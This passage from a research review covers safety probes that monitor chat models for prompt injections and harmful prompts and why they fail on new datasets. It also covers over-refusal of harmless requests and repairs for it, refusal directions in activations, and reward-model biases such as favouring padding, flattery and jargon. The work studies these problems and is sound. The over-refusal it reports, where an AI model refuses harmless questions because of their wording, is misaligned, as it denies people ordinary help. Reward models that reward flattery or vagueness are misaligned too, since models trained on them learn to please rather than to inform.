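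The definition of retention gives another reason to expect little change. A feature that got its weight from Mosscap had already lost most of it in the round that left Mosscap out, so deleting the feature could hardly affect the score on Mosscap. Deleting it could help only on other datasets, where the feature might still have been misleading.

Fomin also tried several standard methods for making a classifier work on new data sources. The table gives the change in overall accuracy, measured on whole datasets held out of training, and includes a similar removal of shortcut features on Gemma.

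| Attempted repair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training the representation so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
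| Removing 22 shortcut features on Gemma | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The first method's effect varied widely across datasets and training runs.

The most informative failure was the projection, which raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead changed overall accuracy by an average of only 0.02 points across ten trials, so the damage came from removing these particular directions. The safety probe also relied on them more than chance would predict, since they contained 9.2% of its weight vector, compared with about 0.4% expected for 16 random directions out of 4,096.

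The directions that identify a dataset therefore overlap with those that the probe uses to detect attacks, so removing the dataset directions also removes some of the information about attacks. The mixed length direction had the same problem. The overlap may come partly from the way Fomin found the directions. Knowing that a prompt is malicious rules out the harmless datasets, so training a classifier to name the dataset rewards using signs of an attack. Kumar, Tan and Sharma's proof about probes for correlated properties predicts this kind of contamination. The overlap could then arise even if the chat model represented source and harm separately.

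Fomin declines to claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and describes the overlap as consistent with entanglement but not proof of it. Fomin proposes using retention scores to help explain why the classifier flagged a prompt. An auditor would normally rank features by activation times weight. Multiplying by retention as well moves the dataset-dependent features down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

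### Sparse features or raw activations

Fomin's SAE probe generalised worse than a plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE features are meant to correspond to meaningful concepts, which might be expected to help. With whole datasets left out, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.838, against 0.912 for the plain probe. The plain probe used a later layer, but one trained on the same layer as the SAE was still more accurate, at 82.3% against 74.5%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent, in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

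But on Gemma-3-27B the order was reversed, with the SAE probe at 76.2% and the plain probe at 68.3%. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the plain probe was slightly better overall, but the SAE probe caught every InjecAgent attack, while the plain probe from the same layer caught 29%.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) has the broadest comparison. It tests whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes improves performance on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes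 when some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language. SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression here too. In a small follow-up, they had a language model rank each probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved AUC on the changed data by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the three tasks examined. SAE features also helped reveal spurious correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results. Since SAEs don't consistently improve accuracy, the case for using them in an audit depends on how easily a person can read their features.

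### Checking probes against simple cues

A simple cue can outperform a probe. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), an audit, includes a test in which a chatbot takes on different personas and the probe has to predict whether a follow-up request succeeds. On Llama, the length of the chatbot's response predicted this with an AUC of 0.995, while the probe reached 0.728. Length also beat the probe on two of the other three model families. This task differs from detecting harmful prompts, and the cue is the length of the response, not the prompt. But without the comparison, readers might have taken the probe's AUC of 0.728 as evidence that it had found something about safety.

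Li and colleagues also found faults in their own data for another test. The prompts had item numbers that correlated with the labels, and copies of the same request could appear in both training and test data. They fixed the numbering, put all copies of a request in the same split and trained new probes to predict from the prompt whether the model's response would be unsafe. On Llama, the AUC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where recognising a harmful dataset would not help. The labels came from other language models, so the probes may share some of those models' errors.

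Punctuation alone can reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that every AdvBench prompt ends with a punctuation mark, while only 0.1% of prompts in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, do. Checking for final punctuation separates the two datasets with an AUC above 0.99. Many studies combine these datasets, as do some of the experiments in *False Sense of Security*.

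However, Llorente-Saguer still found a direction that worked on new datasets after removing the final punctuation, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts as training data. Across 12 small models, the direction separated HarmBench requests from new Alpaca prompts with an average AUC of 0.961, and from the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest with an average AUC of 0.979. The XSTest result is hard to explain by alarming words alone.

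This is much better than Wang and colleagues' results on HarmBench, but the two studies differ in several ways. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench, which resembles HarmBench, and measured ranking instead of accuracy at a fixed threshold. Fomin's results suggest that the resemblance matters. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time to 44.6% when both were left out together.

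The word-counting test in *False Sense of Security* compared probes and word-based classifiers only on familiar data. Li and colleagues tested both on prompts from an outside source, where their probes for harmful prompts had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886 and a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.607. Probes can therefore learn something about harm that carries over to new data better than vocabulary does, even if both do equally well on familiar data.

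A better-designed test set can also rule out simple cues in advance. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied requests paired with a photograph. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. They found that a classifier could do well from the image alone on all five public test sets they examined.

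They then built groups of four examples by pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule based on the image alone or the text alone can rank the unsafe example first in at most half the groups. Probes on two models did so in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, so they must have used both the image and the request. But when Zhang and colleagues applied probes trained on existing test sets to a different test set, AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67.

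### Attempts to make probes generalise

Fomin later worked on improving the activations instead of removing features from them. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026), the monitoring system adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the response the user sees.

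The researchers used 13 datasets and left one out of training at a time. The table shows the average change in AUC, in percentage points, on the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
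| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped on Llama and Gemma even when the labels A and B had no meaning. Qwen's probe was already more accurate, which left less room for improvement. David and Fomin do not know why meaningless labels work. Being asked to classify may make any property of the input easier to read, or it may activate what the model has already learned about safety.

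Meaningful labels mattered more at a strict threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts and no instruction, the probe on Llama caught an average of 31% of the malicious prompts in each unfamiliar dataset. It caught 51% with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and 22% with A and B. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap that Fomin measured.

Google's paper *Building production-ready probes for Gemini* (2026) describes probes the company has put into production to monitor its Gemini models. These probes combine information from the whole input instead of reading the activations at one token. One type learns how much weight to give each token, another uses the highest-scoring tokens, and a third applies a small neural network at every token.

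David and Fomin tested the same types of probe on their three open models. On Llama, reading the whole input raised the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets from 0.898 to about 0.93 without an instruction. The best instruction gave the single-token probe a slightly larger gain. Adding an instruction improved the whole-input probes by another 1.6 to 2.3 points on average. The tests used chat-style prompts, so they don't show how well such probes work on long documents or an AI agent's tool calls.

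## Models that refuse harmless requests because of their wording

Wording can mislead chat models as well as the probes and guard models that monitor them, usually making the chat models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones for contrast. One version of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, and called such questions "not meaningful". The paper attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain safety-related words and phrases.

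OR-Bench is a larger test, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in 10 categories. It includes a hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

Recent models do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, by its strict count, they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in a newer test, FalseReject. Some refusals come from a separate classifier run by the provider rather than from the chat model. Claude Opus 5 left 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts unanswered, and such a classifier had blocked nearly three quarters of those.

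### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of over-refusal in the examples that teach a model to refuse. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for instance, has harmless parts, such as the words "Can you help me" and the task of creating a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse the harmless parts too. The researchers call these parts refusal triggers.

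GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrote the request to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. The researchers kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it.

They then trained models with a weighted loss:

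L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused the triggers and three sets of paraphrases. This version was originally "uncensored", meaning it rarely refused anything.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
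| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With α at 1, the training included no harmless requests, and the model learned to refuse almost everything. With α at 0.2, paraphrasing a trigger made almost no difference to how often the model refused, so it was responding to more than exact words. It refused less often as the content moved away from the harmful original.

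Xue and colleagues also compared activations, using a version of Llama 2 that they had trained only on refusals. For each request in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar activations at the final token. They measured similarity as the cosine between two sets of activations, averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. Refused requests were more similar to the triggers than accepted ones were. This result is a correlation, and the paper shows it only in a graph.

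### Retraining with the triggers

If triggers cause over-refusal, pairing them with helpful answers should reduce it. For the harmless part of the training data, Xue and colleagues compared 248 such pairs with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning: Alpaca, triggers | Reinforcement learning: Alpaca, triggers |
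|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2%, 21.1% | 6.7%, 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0%, 56.0% | 67.0%, 18.0% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Database (SQL) tasks | 0.8% | 99.1%, 5.4% | 2.1%, 1.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9%, 59.2% | 98.5%, 57.1% |
| **Harmful requests not refused** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4%, 8.0% | 8.2%, 25.3% |
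| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0%, 3.0% | 0%, 5.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0%, 2.1% | 0.3%, 9.7% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal compared with Alpaca, but the models still refused more than half of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. They also refused fewer harmful requests. After reinforcement learning with the triggers, the model failed to refuse a quarter of the requests in SORRY-Bench, three times as many as with Alpaca.

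The model fine-tuned with Alpaca refused 96% of school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. It had apparently learned to refuse very broadly, so some of the improvement may come from correcting this broad refusal rather than its response to particular triggers.

Another comparison supports the trigger explanation better. When the researchers replaced the triggers in the fine-tuning data with looser paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55–60%, about the same as with Alpaca. Harmless examples therefore helped most when they closely matched the harmful ones. Dixon and colleagues had similarly found that harmless uses of identity terms helped toxicity classifiers, while random texts did not.

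Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* shows that this method can overcount or undercount refusals. The search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who considered the whole response put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which words its refusals conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The error may be smaller for models that have just learned stock refusals. Refusal phrases also misled some of the guard models tested by Feng and colleagues.

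Another option is to change the refusals in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases, which reduced false refusals and preserved safety, according to a summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026).

### A paired test of sensitive words

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tested more directly whether models refuse because of particular words. They worked with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. To find the words that mattered, they masked each token xᵢ of a harmful request X in turn and measured how much the probability of a reference refusal changed:

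sensitivity of xᵢ = | average of [log p(yₜ given X without xᵢ) − log p(yₜ given X)] |

The average covers the tokens yₜ of the refusal. For each request, the researchers kept up to 15 of the most sensitive tokens and had GPT-4o write a harmless request that included them. In one example, a request for insider trading tips became a request about presenting unpublished research on financial markets. Not all of the retained words are alarming. The list for that example included "begin" and "sophisticated" as well as "unpublished".

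They made 150 such pairs and tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One had ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning, and the other had their repair. The repair adds similarly constructed harmless requests to the training data. It also trains the model to give the same safe response when it can't attend to the chat formatting around the request.

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
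|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| DeShortcut-Align | 98.0% | 32.7% |

After ordinary training, the model refused the harmless requests almost as often as it handled the harmful ones safely. The repair prevented most of these false refusals with little loss of safety, but the model still refused a third of the harmless requests.

The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the words, because GPT-4o changed much of each request besides its intent, and there was no control group of similar harmless requests without the sensitive words. The model still solved 91.8% of the problems on a maths test, so it did not refuse everything. The test also favours the repair, because the same procedure produced the harmless requests for training and testing.

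The repair lowered the average refusal rate on XSTest, FalseReject and OKTest from 74.3% to 31.0%. The model had refused only 1.7% before any safety training, so the repair removed much, but far from all, of the over-refusal that safety training had introduced. On a wider set of tests, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 99.9% to 97.1%.

Most of this improvement came from the added harmless requests. Without them, the average refusal rate was 70.0%, compared with 28.7% without the formatting part of the repair. The choice of words in the added requests mattered less. In experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 48.7% of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words from the harmful ones reduced this to 35.3%, and using the most sensitive words reduced it to 28.0%. The random words also reduced safety more.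 The model handled 80.2% of harmful requests safely with the random words, compared with 85.9% with the sensitive words and 90.2% with no added requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

These experiments show what makes a model refuse, but not whether it mistakes the harmless request for a harmful one. Early work on the internal mechanism did not distinguish refusing a request from judging it harmful. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. They computed it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Strengthening the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and edits to it can also make the model less safe.

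Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this difference of means could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it accepted.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the last token of the user's request, but closer to those for refused harmful requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's markers. The activations therefore reflected harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

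Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

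When the researchers added the refusal direction to a harmful request, the reply changed from "Certainly" to "No". This suggests that the direction promotes words like "No" whatever the question, so the unchanged reply about the cake doesn't show that the model still represented the request as harmless. In a discussion of the work, the researchers accepted that the direction may produce refusal words rather than represent a decision to decline.

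Still, the results at the two positions suggest that a model can represent a request as harmless and refuse it anyway. In such cases, the fault arises after the model has distinguished harmless from harmful requests, and a repair could use that distinction. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, that compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

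The same results make Xue and colleagues' comparison of hidden states harder to interpret. Their model refused most of the triggers, and they measured similarity at the final token. If that token comes after the chat format's markers, refused requests could resemble the triggers only because the model was about to refuse both.

The harmfulness signal may not make a better monitor in practice. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that such monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate. It also cites work by Karne in which guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. A harmfulness direction may also partly represent which dataset a prompt came from, as other probes do.

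### More than one refusal direction

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, and others concerned questions with missing details or tasks the model couldn't do. They computed one of the directions from over-refusal on XSTest. In Gemma 2, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

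Despite these differences, the directions had much the same effect on whether the model refused. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the model initially refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations raised the refusal rate to 92–100% for harmful requests and 93–100% for harmless ones. The paper reports the same trade-off at lower strengths, which matters because adding a direction strongly enough to cause this many refusals would hide most differences between directions. The style of refusal did differ. Some directions produced moral objections, for example, and others produced short expressions of confusion.

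Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. They scored each SAE feature j by how much more often it was active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered:

Δⱼ = (share of refused harmful requests with j active) − (share of answered harmless requests with j active)

Among each category's top features, a small group was shared by many categories, and a larger number were specific to one or a few. The most widely shared features responded to content such as illicit requests and disinformation. The more specific ones included features for harassment and for requests that treat the model as human.

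The shared features help explain why different directions have such similar effects. For each category, the researchers averaged the directions of the top ten features. Adding this average to the activations again increased both correct and false refusals. Random features had a much weaker effect.

The labels are less certain, because several shared features got harm-related labels on one dataset and labels about the model's abilities on another. The score also compares requests that differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so it can't show which of the two a feature represents.

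### Removing only the false refusals

If correct and false refusals share features, an edit aimed at false refusals may remove correct ones too. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" It compared an edit to the general refusal direction with one that depends on the task.

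| Edit | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| General refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Task-specific | 0% | 30% |

The general edit removed more correct refusals than false ones. The task-specific edit eliminated the false refusals but also removed more than half of the correct ones, many more than the retraining in DeShortcut-Align did.

Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the activations. Over-refused requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task, and the direction from answered to refused requests varied between tasks. But all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. The researchers extend the analysis to seven more tasks in an appendix.

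*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) tries to protect correct refusals by changing the false-refusal direction w before subtracting it. The method finds w by comparing harmless requests that look harmful with ordinary harmless ones. Because w overlaps with v, the direction for correct refusals, the method projects v out of w, which leaves w′ at right angles to v.

In Maskey and colleagues' model, the cosine between the average over-refusal direction and the harmful-refusal direction was 0.41 at one layer. At that overlap, w′ would keep 91% of w's length, leaving most of the false-refusal direction to subtract.

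This step protects only the direction v. The results from Joad and colleagues suggest that correct refusals also depend on other directions, which the edit could still disturb. If over-refusal varies by task, a single w will fit some tasks better than others.

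## Rewriting answers to find what a reward model prefers

Unlike editing a refusal direction, testing a reward model with counterfactual pairs doesn't require access to the model's activations, only its scores. The hard parts are changing only one feature of an answer at a time and knowing which features to test.

### Edits that flip a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, tried to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness, verbosity and appropriateness (which covers politeness), they had GPT-4o pick out the relevant words in each answer and rewrite the answer around them, making the preferred answer worse or the other answer better. They called an edit a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's preference and a semifactual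 if it did not. Attributes whose edits often reverse the preference presumably matter more to the reward model.

The researchers applied this method to three small reward models. On a harmlessness dataset, the model called v2 changed its preference most often when an edit made the preferred answer more harmful, less neutral, more revealing of private information or more willing to answer. Only v2 had been trained on that dataset, so the method found a difference the researchers had reason to expect.

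Another model, v1, has the same architecture as v2 but different training data. In one example, both models preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number over one that tried to identify the number's owner. Making the safe answer less polite or more assertive reversed v1's preference but not v2's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 preferred the safe answer because of its tone, not because it protected privacy.

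The edits also revealed a fault that was not on the list. To make a reply less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?", and v2 scored one of these rude replies higher than the original. The researchers then tested 110 pairs of replies with and without the phrase. The rude version scored higher in 75% of pairs with the third small model, 56% with v2 and 51% with v1. With two larger models that ranked well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored higher in 30% and 15% of pairs.

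Reversals are a rough measure of an attribute's effect. An edit that lowers a score by one point reverses the preference if the answer led by half a point, but not if it led by two. GPT-4o also had instructions to make the answer better or worse overall, so an edit for verbosity may have changed more than verbosity. A reward model should respond to many of the 15 attributes, so a reversal isn't necessarily a fault.

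### Rewriting twice

RATE, the double-rewrite method from Reber and colleagues, estimates the size of an attribute's effect. Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be versions that a language model has rewritten to have or lack the attribute. The estimate for one answer is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

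In both cases, δ is the score of a rewrite with the attribute minus the score of a rewrite without it. The estimated effect is the average of δ over all answers.

Two film reviews from the experiment with vowels and typos show the size of the error that this cancels.

| Original review | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
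| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The auditor could estimate the effect of the vowel in three ways:

- **Comparing the originals** gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- **Comparing each original with its first rewrite** gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
- **Comparing the two rewrites** gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

Only the last estimate is free of the typos, which GPT-4o had corrected in both rewrites.

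Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average if two conditions hold: the stray changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they change the reward by the same amount whatever the answer's other properties. The second condition means, for example, that a typo lowers the reward as much in a short answer as in a long one.

When the attribute is length, the rewriter's stray changes may well depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening the answer. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points for extra length and 0.5 for an extra fact. If the rewriter adds a fact whenever it lengthens an answer and drops one whenever it shortens an answer, the two rewrites differ in both length and facts, and RATE would report a length effect of 0.7 rather than 0.2.

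The researchers tested length in a case where they roughly knew the answer, because a classifier that detects positive sentiment in film reviews should mostly ignore length. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As they did, the difference between the average scores of long and short reviews changed sharply and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

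On leading reward models, comparing average scores gave larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The choice of method also affects whether a repair seems to have worked. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to fix several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. Under RATE, the improvement on length appears smaller than it first seemed, and the new model may penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from naive measurement.

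### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite and still found a preference for length. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of rewritten answers. On average, four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority preferred it 33.7% of the time. This is compatible with the small average effects that RATE found, because the percentages measure how often the longer answer scored higher, not how much higher. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority.

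Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

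| Feature | Change in how often the models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these increases as overcorrection, because the reward models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often.

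The design of the repair data makes overcorrection likely. GPT-4o added the feature only to rejected answers, so in the new examples the feature always predicts rejection. Karne's guard model had the same problem when indirect wording appeared only in harmful requests. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature might prevent overcorrection. The test may also overstate how well the repair works, because similar GPT-4o instructions produced both the training examples and the test pairs. Scores on RewardBench, which does not use these rewrites, hardly changed.

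### An explainer trained on score changes

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features itself. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers and describes what may have earned one of them the higher score, for example "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". It first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers then test its proposals on the reward model. For a proposed feature m, they add m to the lower-scoring answer L and remove it from the higher-scoring answer H. The proposal passes if

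R(L with m added) > R(L) and R(H with m removed) < R(H)

Further training teaches the explainer to prefer proposals that pass the tests to ones that fail. On new pairs, 38% to 48% of its proposals passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. More than half of its proposals still failed at least one test, even though any score change in the right direction counts as a success.

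He et al. compare each original with a single rewrite, so the effects of unintended changes don't cancel out. In one of their examples, the proposed feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The edit added that question and raised the score from −4.2 to −1.7, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which may account for some of the increase.

To look for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they ran the explainer on 50 pairs of answers. They kept a feature only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered the results into six candidates:

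- **Padding:** repeating the same content at greater length.
- **Polished style:** using formal or technical wording to seem expert.
- **Mirroring:** restating details that the user has already given.
- **Broadening:** adding related topics that the user didn't ask about.
- **Assertiveness:** using firmer wording than the content supports.
- **Quantified uncertainty:** adding precise-looking confidence levels or ranges.

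GPT-4o added each candidate feature to rejected answers from another preference dataset. A second GPT-4o call checked that the feature was present and that the chosen answer was still better. The researchers repeated the process for two other reward models, then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of these edited pairs and ordinary ones. As a control, they fine-tuned copies on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy. Each cell gives the score before fine-tuning, after the control fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the mix.

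| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

The repair beat the control on both bias tests for every model, so the targeted examples probably helped. But ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, it produced about a third for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral.

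The repaired RM-Mistral lost 1.3 points on JudgeBench and the control lost 1.9, so the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the targeted examples. The repaired Skywork model lost 0.4 points on JudgeBench, and its score on RewardHackBench's flattery category fell from 79.5 to 77.1. The paper doesn't estimate how much these results vary between runs, which matters most for Skywork because its changes were small.

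These repairs retrain the reward model. Fein and colleagues and *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edit its activations or the final layer that computes the score.

### Finding a bias nobody named

RewardExplainer has no fixed list of attributes, but the prompt for GPT-4o's initial explanations listed examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, "prestige language" and confidence. Three of the six candidates closely match these examples. The explainer's training data also included pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that the explainer can identify which familiar biases a reward model has, but it is weaker evidence that the explainer can find new ones.

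Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, come closer to an open search. They show a language model several answers to a prompt with their scores and ask what the high-scoring answers have in common, without mentioning biases. Other language models then rewrite answers to add or remove each suggested attribute A, which gives two measurements:

- R(A) is the average change in reward when an answer has the attribute.
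- J(A) is how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, prefers the answer with the attribute.

An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't. The search keeps the most promising attributes, uses a language model to generate variations of them, and repeats. The surviving candidates must then pass a test with three different rewriters, so the result is less likely to come from one rewriter's quirks.

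The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The strangest result came from questions about the model's political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the search went on from there:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
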